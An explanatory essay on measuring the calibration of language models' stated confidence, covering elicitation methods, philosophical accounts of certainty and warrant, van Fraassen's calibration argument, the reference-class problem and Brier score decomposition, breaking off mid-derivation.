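# Calibration of language model confidence without attributing inner certainty to the model

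## What stated confidence is and what it means for it to be calibrated

Stated confidence is a probability, or a verbal hedge such as "probably", that a language model outputs about a claim. For example, a model asked who directed the film *Fight Club*, and for a percentage along with the answer, might reply "David Fincher, 80% confident". The answer is right, but that doesn't settle whether 80% was a good number. A wrong answer would also have been consistent with it, because an 80% chance of being right leaves a one in five chance of being wrong.

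To judge a stated confidence percentage, one has to collect many answers given with that same percentage and count how many were right. Wrong answers should also get lower percentages than right ones, because otherwise the percentages don't help in choosing which answers to check. How strong the grounds for a claim are and how sure anyone feels of it are separate questions.

### How a model produces the number

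Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token at random, using these probabilities as weights. Keeling and Street (2024) describe this as a weighted lottery in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. After "Who directed Fight Club?" the draw may produce "David". The software appends "David" to the question and runs the model on the longer text, and the next draw may produce "Fincher".

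A model generates a confidence percentage the same way it generates the rest of its reply. *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to express confidence, splits a phrase like "Confidence: 80%" into a fixed opening and one token from the numbers 0 to 100, each of which has its own probability. The number can depend on the question and the answer, since both come before it in the text. Experiments are needed to find out whether something inside the network tracks the answer's chance of being right and affects the number, because the format of the reply doesn't guarantee this.

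The stated 80 is also different from the probability of the token "80". Suppose a reply begins with "0." and the model then gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.2, the digit 8 a probability of 0.5 and the digit 9 a probability of 0.3. The most common reply starts with 0.8, but three replies in ten start with 0.9. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this spread by averaging the midpoints of the digits' ranges (0.85 for the digit 8), weighted by the digits' probabilities. In this example the average is 0.86, which may not appear in any single reply.

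Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, the model always chooses the most probable token. At 1, it samples tokens according to the probabilities it computed. Values in between favour the probable tokens more strongly than those probabilities would.

### Three ways to get a number

Researchers get a confidence figure for an answer in three main ways, and an example about *Fight Club* can illustrate all three. The figures in the example are invented, most of them by Keeling and Street.

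The simplest way to get a confidence level from a model is to ask for one, and the answer is its stated confidence. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI prompted models for a best guess and a percentage on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that each have a single answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) adapts the same prompt. In the running example, the stated confidence is 80%. This method works with any model that outputs text, but models don't always give a usable number. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini produced a readable stated confidence on only 3 of 50 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

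Sampling agreement measures how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question many times. If it answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials, the figure is 95%. If it answers Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the figure for Fincher is 40%. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) instead uses the share of answer pairs that match, which would be about 34% in the second example. Temperature also affects the result, since at 0 the repeats would be nearly identical and almost every answer would score close to 100%. Wei and colleagues drew 100 answers per question at temperature 1. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the parameters that no longer affect that model, so anyone who samples from it has to accept the provider's default.

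Token-probability methods use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens directly, without sampling answers. One method, called P(True), gives the model a statement, such as "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?", and takes the probability of the token "True", say 75%. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) instead uses the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, so that a long answer does not score low merely because of its length.

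Both versions need access to the weights, which providers do not always give. Users in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote an error message stating that reasoning models do not support token probabilities, although one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1. Researchers without access sometimes use the same name for a different procedure. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a P(True) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model wrote out in a second reply, which is stated confidence by the definitions used here.

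### How far the three numbers disagree

For the same answer about the film, the model wrote 80%, the answer recurred in 95% of samples, and one word in one sample had a probability of 75%. Even if no one has made a mistake, these numbers need not match each other or the chance that the answer is right.

A model's repeated answers can agree more often than the answer is likely to be right. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat each produce the result of a coin flip five times, and both returned "heads" every time. Sampling agreement was 100% for an outcome whose probability is one half. This mismatch is more troublesome for factual questions. Meyer and colleagues put trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, kept 99 after checking the answer key, and drew three further answers to each. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine wrong answers all three times,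 and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. With so few errors the proportions are rough, but even one such case shows that unanimous answers can be wrong.

Stated confidence and token probability also differ widely, at least in some models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability on the same items. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found stated confidence less reliable than token probability.

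Kim and Kang give a reason for caution about any such ranking. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, holding each answer and its stated confidence fixed and varying only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. A right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one about 57% of the time after the bare question and about 76% of the time after the original prompt, where chance would be 50%. The equivalent figure for stated confidence was 70% in both settings. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the context clearly reversed whether token probability or stated confidence ranked the answers better.

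Most of the change in ranking appeared when the prompt asked for a short guess without mentioning confidence. This is probably because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence. A name on its own is an unusual way to begin, so it gets a low probability even if it is a good answer.

Stated confidence also depends on the format used to elicit it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. Ranking the answers by confidence gave almost unrelated orders across the three formats. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but in more than a quarter of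 those cases the same model passed when points were at stake. With a 90% chance of being right, answering earns 0.7 points on average and passing earns none, so passing is inconsistent with a stated confidence of 90 or higher.

These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the instability looks milder in larger ones. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence request for DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5 with the answer held fixed, the stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average. The wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across the 80% line, which still matters to anyone who acts on a cut-off.

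### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

If a model labels 100 answers "80% confident" and 80 of them are right, its stated confidence is calibrated at that level. It is calibrated overall if the share of right answers also matches the stated confidence at every other level the model uses. The same definition applies to the other two kinds of number.

Measuring calibration requires grading each answer as right or wrong, and grading mistakes directly affect the result. If a correct answer with high stated confidence is marked wrong, the model appears to overstate its confidence. In the trivia experiment, automatic grading put DeepSeek's accuracy at 86%. After Meyer and colleagues checked the supposed errors by hand and dropped one disputed question, it was 91%.

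Overconfidence here means the amount by which a model's average stated confidence exceeds its accuracy, not a character flaw. If a model's stated confidence averages 80% over 100 answers and 65 are right, its overconfidence is 15 points. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions and found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, a gap of nine points. A gap of zero does not prove calibration, because stated confidence that is too high on some questions can cancel out stated confidence that is too low on others.

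Discrimination is how well the confidence numbers separate right answers from wrong ones. In the original hundred answers, 80 were right and every answer was labeled 80%. The labels were perfectly calibrated but had no discrimination, so a reader couldn't use them to find the 20 errors. If the model had instead output 100% on the 80 right answers and 0% on the 20 wrong ones, both calibration and discrimination would have been perfect.

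Choosing a method on calibration alone can mean choosing the less useful one. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with sampling agreement on 842 questions, of which the models had answered about 28% correctly. After rescaling, stated confidence was better calibrated because it stayed close to that overall rate, but sampling agreement separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well by their measure.

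*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a confidence percentage, give a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. Such figures barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and they greatly overstate accuracy on any hard set of questions.

Calibration is also easier to repair afterwards than discrimination. If answers labelled 90% turn out right 70% of the time, one can relabel them 70%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses "temperature scaling" to make this kind of correction, which adjusts the confidence figures without changing how tokens are sampled. The correction keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so discrimination does not change.

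### What the check uses, and how people report it

Each of these tests needs only the number the model output for each answer and whether that answer was right. A person could compute the result without any view on what happens inside the model, or on whether anything there should be called confidence.

Some researchers describe confidence in terms close to what they measured. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) computes confidence from repeated answers to medical questions and calls it an "answer-stability measure". More often, researchers use mental terms. *When to Trust Context* (2025) averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and presents the result as how strongly the model "believes" its answer. Michael and colleagues use both styles for the same two averages, writing in their results that models "verbally report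 88% confidence" and in their abstract that models are "too sure they are right".

Describing a model in mental terms may be harmless shorthand, or it may be a further claim that needs its own evidence. Keeling and Street distinguish between measuring a credence, which is a degree of belief that the model has, and merely eliciting a probability by some procedure. They note that a calibrated number is enough for someone deciding how much weight to give an answer, whether or not any belief lies behind it. But they also argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally. We therefore need to ask whether stated confidence can be assessed without assuming that the model is certain or uncertain of anything, and what is lost by dropping that assumption.

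## Two kinds of certainty: how sure someone is and how good the grounds are

The word "certain" has two uses in English, and the question about language models depends on distinguishing them. Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Certainty*, separates them by grammar. "John is certain that Bush is president" describes John, while "It is certain that Bush is president" describes the proposition and how strongly the speaker's evidence supports it.

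In philosophy, a person has psychological certainty when they are wholly convinced of a claim. A claim has epistemic certainty when the grounds for it are as strong as possible. Warrant is the more general term for how strong the grounds for a claim are, however convinced anyone is.

### Each without the other

Moon's *Certainty* gives the example of Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous but has no good evidence for it. Fred is psychologically certain of something that is not epistemically certain. Conversely, Fred's evidence might make it epistemically certain that some vaccines are safe while he remains unconvinced.

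Stanley discusses a milder case from the philosopher Peter Unger. An examiner asks a student for the date of the Battle of Hastings. The student fumbles, then says 1066 without much confidence. The student has read the date somewhere and remembers it correctly, so the examiner concludes that the student knows the answer. The case shows that a person's confidence can fall well short of their grounds. It isn't quite a case of epistemic certainty without psychological certainty, because knowledge may require less than the strongest possible grounds.

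Being convinced of a belief is also different from being unable to give it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) gives the example of a mother who cannot stop believing that her son is innocent of a murder, but is tortured by doubt. Persistence is therefore weak evidence of conviction even in people, which is a reason to be careful about inferring conviction when a language model repeats the same answer every time.

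The two kinds of certainty are still related. Moon accepts Bob Beddor's proposal that a proposition is epistemically certain for a person exactly when that person ought to be psychologically certain of it. The word "ought" allows for cases like Fred's, because people are not always as sure as they should be.

### From certainty to degrees of confidence

Roderick Firth divided epistemic certainty into two further senses in 1967. In the truth-evaluating sense, a belief is certain if it could not have been false. In the warrant-evaluating sense, a belief is certain if it has the highest degree of justification.

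Suppose someone guesses that 7,919 is a prime number. The belief is necessarily true, but the guesser has no grounds for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such cases as a problem for the truth-evaluating sense of certainty, because any belief in a necessary truth would count as certain, however badly someone arrived at it. The problem for the warrant-evaluating sense is how to define the "highest" degree of warrant. If everyone were deeply ignorant, the best-justified belief that anyone held might still have weak support, and might be false.

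Most claims of practical interest are not certain in either sense, so the distinction must also cover degrees of certainty. A degree of psychological certainty is a credence. Beddor proposes that a claim's degree of epistemic certainty is its probability on the evidence. Moon reports that Beddor supports this by observing that "It's 99% likely that the Mets will win" and "It's 99% certain that the Mets will win" seem interchangeable. Both sentences are about the evidence, so a nervous fan could accept either one and still feel far from sure.

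Of Firth's two senses, the one concerning warrant already comes in degrees, because grounds can be stronger or weaker. A single claim cannot be 80% true, so the natural substitute for degrees of truth is a frequency, such as the share of claims of a certain kind that are true. A calibration test measures this frequency, so it bears directly on a graded version of the truth-evaluating sense, but a conclusion about warrant requires a further argument.

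### Three readings of "probably"

Verbal hedges raise the same issue. Suppose a forecaster says it will probably rain today, and it stays dry. Whether she said anything false depends on what "probably" meant in her sentence.

She may have been reporting her own state of mind, in which case her sentence was true as long as she thought rain likely, even though the day was dry. Or she may have been making a claim about the evidence. Pinto, following Bob Ennis, develops an account of this kind, on which what is probable is what people are justified in treating in a certain way. On this reading, her sentence could still be true on a dry day, but it would be false if the evidence had favored sunshine, however sincerely she expected rain.

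Stephen Toulmin defended the view that "probably" marks an assertion as guarded and describes neither the speaker nor the evidence. As Botting (2018) explains in *Toulmin's modal qualifiers*, a forecaster who says "It will probably rain" asserts that it will rain, and "probably" shows how far she commits herself without adding to what she asserts. If it doesn't rain, her assertion was false, but listeners have less to hold against her than if she had said "It will rain". J. O. Urmson made a related point in 1952 about phrases such as "I believe" in "It will rain, I believe", which indicate how much the listener should rely on the rest of the sentence.

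In *Calibration*, van Fraassen (1983) shows a weakness in the report reading by comparing probability talk with promising. A man says "I promise to give you a horse" but does not hand one over. The next day he claims that he broke no promise and only lied, because he had falsely stated that he was promising. His defence fails because saying the words was itself making a promise. Similarly, van Fraassen argues, someone who says that rain seems likely may imply a fact about their own attitude, but is mainly expressing a judgement. He treats a broadcast forecast of 0.6 the same way, as the meteorologist's professional opinion, which respected colleagues need not share exactly.

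This argument still involves the speaker's mind, because on van Fraassen's account there is an attitude to express. The guarded-commitment reading also requires someone who can make a commitment and answer for it. For a language model's "probably", that might have to be the company that offers the model, or a user who repeats the answer to others. Only the reading about evidence makes no reference to the speaker.

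Outcomes cannot show whether a stated probability reports how sure the speaker is. Weather records show when it rained, but not what the forecaster thought. Forecasters may be badly calibrated even when they sincerely report how sure they are, and someone who copies a colleague's figures without believing them may be well calibrated.

The other two readings are easier to check against outcomes, given many forecasts. If "probably" expresses a degree of commitment, we can count how often claims made with that degree of commitment came true. If it describes the evidence, the same count gives an indirect check. Suppose that on each of a hundred days a forecaster says the evidence makes rain 80% likely, and it rains on 30 of them. Unless the sample of days was very unusual, she has almost certainly misjudged how strongly her evidence supported rain.

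In either case, checking whether the hedge "probably" is calibrated requires first deciding what frequency the word stands for, and speakers and listeners may decide differently. Toulmin's account gives no threshold for how many guarded assertions can turn out false before the guard is too weak.

### Judging a habit by how often it leads to truth

In his essay "Truth and Probability", the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed judging a habit of belief by how often it leads to truth. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.9 in rain whenever the barometer falls, and it rains on 60% of such days. By Ramsey's standard this is a poor habit, and a credence of 0.6 would be best. The idea is still in use. In *Consequences of Calibration*, Williams and Pettigrew (2023) use a passage from the essay as the basis for a condition on how to measure the accuracy of credences.

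Reliabilism applies a similar standard to justification. In a simple version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief is justified if the process that produced it has mostly produced true beliefs. If the process has been right 90% of the time, the next belief it produces has a 90% probability of being true. This standard gives a sensible result for the guess about 7,919. Guesses about whether large numbers are prime are often wrong, so the belief has little warrant even though it could not have been false.

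Reliabilism about belief needs an addition to cover credences, because a credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false. A natural proposal is that a process for forming credences is reliable if its credences are calibrated. Jeff Dunn, Weng Hong Tang and Richard Pettigrew have each developed accounts of justified credence in the reliabilist tradition.

Calibrationism is a related view, which Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, describes as the view that a person's credences should match how reliable that person can expect to be. This can differ from the person's actual record. Suppose a doctor's diagnoses are right 90% of the time, but she has been reading misleading reports that put the figure at 60%. A reliabilist may count a credence of 0.9 in her next diagnosis as justified, while a calibrationist would want something nearer 0.6. Schoenfield accepts that calibrationism explains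 many intuitive judgements but argues that both ways of making it precise face problems.

The doctor's case shows that "good grounds" can mean two things. One is how well her method performs, which an outcome test can measure. The other is what her evidence, including evidence about herself, makes it reasonable for her to believe. An outcome test doesn't measure this, so a misled doctor could do well on the test while believing things she has reason to doubt.

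### Van Fraassen's calibration argument

Van Fraassen instead uses calibration to explain why a person's probabilities should obey the rules of probability. One rule is that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

He begins by distinguishing whether an attitude or a decision is reasonable from whether events vindicate it. When someone decides to spend the evening at the theatre, whether the decision is reasonable depends on what the person knows beforehand, such as the reviews and the price. Whether it is vindicated depends on how good the play is and what else happens that evening. A reasonable decision may turn out badly, but a decision is unreasonable if the person can work out in advance that nothing could vindicate it.

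Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, had already applied this principle to bets. According to the Dutch Book theorem, if someone's odds break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Van Fraassen keeps the structure of the argument but replaces winning money with being calibrated.

He first shows that calibration is a sensible aim for someone who thinks of probabilities as frequencies. Suppose a forecaster sorts days into kinds and knows how often it rains on each kind. It rains on 60 of the 100 days with a falling barometer and on 30 of the 50 days with a sea wind, with no day in both groups. The forecaster announces 0.6 on all 150 days, and it rains on 90 of them, or 60%. In general, combining kinds of day that share a frequency of rain leaves that frequency unchanged, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated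 if the forecaster's frequencies are right for the days in question.

A single forecast can be calibrated in this sense only if it is 0 or 1, because a single claim turns out true either 0% or 100% of the time. It would be absurd to call every other forecast unreasonable, so van Fraassen asks whether the forecast could be calibrated if there were more cases like it. Cases count as alike if the person gives them the same probabilities for every attribute in question. The person's probabilities are potentially calibrated if some possible set of such cases would bring the frequencies as close to those probabilities as one likes.

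His main result is that a person's probabilities for a subject are potentially calibrated exactly when they obey the probability calculus. In one of his examples, someone assigns 0.2 to rain all day, 0.3 to dry all day, and 0.6 to one or the other, which should be 0.5. In any collection of days, the number that are rainy all day or dry all day is the sum of the two separate numbers, so if the separate frequencies are 20% and 30%, the combined frequency must be 50%. Whatever the actual frequencies are, at least one of the person's three probabilities will be off by more than three percentage points.

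The argument depends on checking each kind of claim separately, and van Fraassen shows why with an example that applies to any test that pools different questions. A person answers three questions about each of 100 days, and gives the same three probabilities every day:

| Question | Stated probability | Days on which it was true |
|---|---|---|
| Will it rain? | 0.3 | 0 |
| Will it rain or snow? | 0.5 | 50 |
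| Will it rain, snow or hail? | 0.3 | 60 |

The person gave a probability of 0.3 to 200 claims, and 60 of them (30%) were true. Half of the claims given 0.5 were true. The pooled answers are therefore perfectly calibrated. But the person gave "rain, snow or hail" a lower probability than "rain or snow", which can't be justified because every day with rain or snow is also a day with rain, snow or hail. The mistake is immediately visible in the frequencies for the individual questions.

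Van Fraassen presents consistency between a person's probabilities as a minimum requirement for reasonableness. Meeting it does very little to ensure that the probabilities fit the evidence. Fred could assign 0.99 to the claim that all vaccines are dangerous and 0.01 to its denial. These numbers obey the probability calculus, and one can describe a possible world in which claims like this one are true 99% of the time. Van Fraassen's argument does not require that world to be the actual one.

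Abner Shimony offered another calibration argument, which Weirich (2009) defends with some revisions in *Calibration*. According to Shimony, the goal of degrees of belief is to match estimates of objective probabilities. These estimates obey the probability calculus, so degrees of belief must obey it too if they are to match. This connects belief to the real world, but the quality of the evidence behind the estimates also matters, so Weirich includes strength of evidence in his defence.

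### Two objections and how far they reach

A forecaster may be better calibrated by ignoring good evidence. Suppose instruments indicate a 90% chance of rain on 50 days and a 50% chance on another 50. It rains on 43 days in the first group (86%) and 27 in the second (54%), so forecasts that follow the instruments are off by four percentage points in each group. A forecaster who ignores the instruments and forecasts 70% every day is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on 70 of the 100 days.

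In 1985 Teddy Seidenfeld objected to calibration for similar reasons, arguing that it encourages forecasters to hedge in the short run. This is a serious objection to judging the strength of a forecaster's grounds by a short calibration record, since the forecaster with the better record in this example has set aside the better grounds. Scores that also reward discrimination can correct for this. The example doesn't affect van Fraassen's theorem, because the theorem concerns only whether calibration is possible, and both sets of forecasts pass that test.

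Michael Caie objects to the theorem's premise that it is unreasonable to hold credences that could not be calibrated. In *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, Mahtani explains the objection with a sentence that reads, in plain English: "Annie's credence in this sentence is not 0.5 or higher."

If Annie's credence in the sentence is 0.3, the sentence is true. To test whether 0.3 could be calibrated, we imagine more sentences of the same kind, to each of which Annie also gives 0.3. They are all true as well, so the frequency of truth is 100%. If her credence is 0.8, the sentence and all the others like it are false, and the frequency is 0%. No credence can be calibrated, so by van Fraassen's standard Annie is irrational whatever credence she has, even though she can obey every rule of probability and the sentence isn't paradoxical. Caie thinks this conflicts with the principle that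 people can only be obliged to do what they can do.

Mahtani suggests repairing this by asking whether the credences could be calibrated if they belonged to someone else. Another person could have a credence of 0.3 in sentences about Annie and be calibrated, because that person's credence doesn't affect whether the sentences are true. Caie replied in the comments that he could not see why this would matter. If calibration is a goal for Annie, what matters is how well calibrated the credences would be if she held them. If it is not a goal, it's unclear why anyone should care whether credences could be calibrated in the abstract.

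Caie's reply seems right about goals, but the objection covers only claims whose truth depends on how confident someone is in them. Who directed *Fight Club* does not depend on how confident anyone is, and neither does tomorrow's weather in most circumstances. The problem also does not depend on Annie having a mind. A program that must print a percentage beside the claim "The percentage printed here is below 50" has the same problem, because the claim is always true if it prints 30 and always false if it prints 80. So the objection counts against calibration as a universal requirement of rationality, but gives little reason to distrust calibration as a test of answers to ordinary questions.

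### One claim and several frequencies

Even ordinary questions raise a more general difficulty. A frequency describes a class of claims, but a reader usually wants to know about one claim, which belongs to many classes at once.

Suppose a language model answers that the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, with a stated confidence of 80%. A researcher has graded 1,000 answers that came with the same percentage, this one among them, and found the following (the figures are invented):

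| Class of answers, all with 80% stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Answers that give a date | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Opening dates of railways | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| This answer alone | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The model is perfectly calibrated at 80% on the whole set. But the answer about the railway also belongs to a class in which 60% of answers are right and another in which 90% are. The last row doesn't help either, because someone who knows that the answer is right doesn't need a percentage.

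Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't solve it, because narrow classes contain few answers and their frequencies therefore depend heavily on chance. With only 50 railway answers, three more mistakes would have lowered the share correct from 90% to 84%. One could also narrow the class differently, such as to answers about Liverpool, and get yet another figure.

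Van Fraassen gives a simpler example of how changing reference classes can lead to inconsistent probabilities. Asked whether there will be any precipitation in Toronto today, he consults an almanac, finds that about one day in five has some, and answers 1/5. Asked whether it will snow, he looks outside, sees a cold and overcast December day, and answers 1/3. Each answer might be reasonable on its own, but together they break the rules of probability, because snow is a kind of precipitation and cannot be more likely than precipitation.

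Some defenders of frequencies have looked for rules that pick out the right class. Van Fraassen considers Henry Kyburg's attempt the most successful, but thinks it is too early to say whether it works. He sides with John Venn, who in the nineteenth century allowed people some choice of class. In van Fraassen's view, rationality limits what people may think without always requiring one answer, and the probability calculus can set many of the limits that rules for choosing classes would have set. It would at least rule out the pair of answers about Toronto.

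How much a reader should trust the date of the railway's opening depends on what else the reader knows, so consistency isn't enough. If the reader has only the percentage and the model's overall record, 80% is a sensible figure. A reader who also knows that the model is right about only 60% of dates at that level should be more cautious. One who knows its record on railways can be more confident again, with some allowance for the small sample. A reader who has confirmed the date in a good history book has strong grounds to believe it, whatever the model's record is.

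So the researcher's test supports a policy: it is reasonable to put 80% on this model's answers when it states 80% and nothing else is known. To judge how strong the grounds are for one answer, someone must also decide which class the answer should go in. The test is still useful, because if only 300 of the 1,000 answers had been right, the stated 80% would have been a poor guide for a reader with no further information, and no argument about classes would have changed that.

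### Whose warrant it is

A critic could object that warrant presupposes a believer. On Beddor's definition, a claim is epistemically certain *for* somebody, and Stanley defines epistemic certainty in terms of what a person knows or is in a position to know. If warrant is always warrant for somebody's belief, a model without beliefs has no warrant, and it may seem to make no sense to ask whether its stated confidence fits the strength of the grounds.

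The premise is reasonable, because evidence that nobody has or could get does not make a claim certain for anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does object to tying certainty too closely to individuals. Roderick Chisholm counted a belief as certain, roughly, if it is at least as justified as anything else the person believes. Two people could then have equally good justification for a claim, and it would be certain for only one of them because the other has a better-justified belief about something else. The encyclopedia's objection is that a justification that makes a belief certain for one person should do the same for everyone, but this is still justification for people who have beliefs.

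The objection wrongly assumes that the believer has to be the source of the number. A driver who sees the fuel gauge at a quarter has good reason to believe that the tank is about a quarter full. The belief and the grounds for it are the driver's. The gauge has no beliefs, and a mechanic can test it without supposing otherwise, by putting known amounts of fuel in the tank and comparing them with the position of the needle. If the needle always sits too high, the driver has worse grounds than it appeared, and the mechanic can say so without calling the gauge overconfident in any psychological sense.

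The same holds for probabilities. Suppose two weather forecasters put the chance of rain at 60% and 80%, and their office publishes the average, 70%. Neither forecaster has a credence of 0.7, and the office may have no view beyond its averaging procedure. The published figure can still be well or badly calibrated. A listener who knows that it rains on about 70% of the days with that forecast has good grounds for taking an umbrella, whether or not anyone has a credence of 0.7.

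The critic can reply that the readings get their value from the knowledge of the people who built the gauge and run the weather service. That knowledge may explain why the readings are reliable, but the driver does not need to share it or to know what the engineers believed. Philosophers disagree about what the driver does need for the belief to be justified. A reliabilist could say that a dependable gauge is enough. Others would require the driver to have some reason to think the gauge is dependable, such as having used it for years without running out of fuel. On both views, the justification belongs to the person who relies on the reading.

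A fuel gauge measures one quantity, in one tank, by a mechanism that engineers understand, so a few checks are enough to justify relying on it. A language model gives percentages for claims about railways, medicine and law, and good calibration in one of these areas may not carry over to the others. The reader therefore needs evidence of the model's calibration on questions similar to the one at hand. Deciding which questions count as similar is the reference-class problem again.

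## How stated confidence is scored against outcomes

The main scores for stated confidence can all be worked out from one small set of results. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence (the figures are invented):

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
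| All | 100 | 69 | 0.69 | |

Formally, stated confidence is calibrated if, for every level c that the model uses,

P(right | stated confidence = c) = c.

The left-hand side is the probability that an answer is right, given that it came with confidence c. The shares in the table are estimates of this probability. They match the stated confidence at 0.7 but are ten percentage points below it at 0.9 and 0.5.

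Calibration depends only on the joint distribution of stated confidence and outcomes, which is how often each stated percentage occurs with a right or a wrong answer. A printed list of the same answers and percentages would therefore get the same calibration score as the model.

Expected calibration error is the average size of the gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers. Here it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.07. Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus accuracy, which is also 0.07 (0.76 − 0.69). The two figures are equal only because no gap is negative. If 12 of the 20 answers at 0.5 had been right instead of 8, expected calibration error would still be 0.07, but overconfidence would be 0.03.

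### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. The 50 answers at 0.9 therefore add 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 = 8.5. The other two groups add 6.3 and 5.0, for a total of 19.8, or an average of 0.198 per answer.

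This average mixes two kinds of error. If a share s of the answers in a group is right and all of them have stated confidence c, the average squared error in the group is

s(1 − c)² + (1 − s)c² = (c − s)² + s(1 − s).

The first term on the right is the penalty for stating a confidence that differs from the share of correct answers in the group. The second remains even if the two match, because the group contains both right and wrong answers. For the answers at 0.9, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.16.

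Over all 100 answers, the first term averages 0.007. It is called reliability, although a lower value is better. The second term, which Foster and Hart (2023) call the refinement score in *Calibeating*, averages 0.191. They compare forecasting to sorting days into bins and labeling each bin. Refinement depends only on the sorting, so labels that fit better would improve only reliability.

The usual version of this decomposition, named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, splits refinement again. If the answers were not sorted at all, the second term would be 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139, which is called uncertainty. Sorting them into three groups reduces it by 0.0229, which is called resolution and equals the average squared distance between each group's share right and the overall share. Most of the resolution comes from the 20 answers at 0.5, whose share right is 29 points below the overall figure.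 The full equation is

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty
0.198 = 0.007 − 0.0229 + 0.2139.

It is exact when every answer in a group has the same stated confidence, and approximate when a group covers a range.

Relabelling 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.5 as 0.4 would remove the reliability term and lower the Brier score to 0.191. To score lower, the model would have to better separate right answers from wrong ones or change which answers it gives.

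Uncertainty depends on the share of answers that are right, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that on their four-option questions, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% can expect a score of 0.1875. That is better than the 0.198 in the example, even though the guesser is right 25% of the time and the model 69%. The same problem arises when two models answer the same questions with different accuracy. A lower Brier score therefore doesn't always indicate better calibration.

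### A constant forecaster

If the model had stated 0.69 for all 100 answers, its expected calibration error would be zero, because 69% of the answers were right. Its resolution would also be zero, and its Brier score would be 0.2139, worse than the miscalibrated model's 0.198.

Foster and Hart give a more extreme case, in which it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster gives 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another gives 50% every day. Over an even number of days both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third forecaster, who gives 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, is badly calibrated, since it rains every time the forecast is 75%, but has a Brier score of 0.0625, a quarter of the constant forecaster's. Anyone who noticed the pattern could correct the third forecaster's numbers by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%.

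Real models can come close to the constant forecaster. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, rescaled stated confidence stayed at or below 0.50 in nine of the ten test conditions. Its Brier score was 0.1713, compared with 0.1465 for sampling agreement. A constant forecast equal to the models' accuracy would have scored about 0.202.

*CALIBER* (2026), which studies confidence before and after a model's reasoning, therefore reports a separate measure of discrimination called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.67 for the 100 answers in the table and would be 0.5 if every answer had the same stated confidence.

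### Why the Brier score is proper

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the actual probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The equation for the squared error in a group also shows that the Brier score is strictly proper. If an answer has probability p of being right and the report is r, the expected score is

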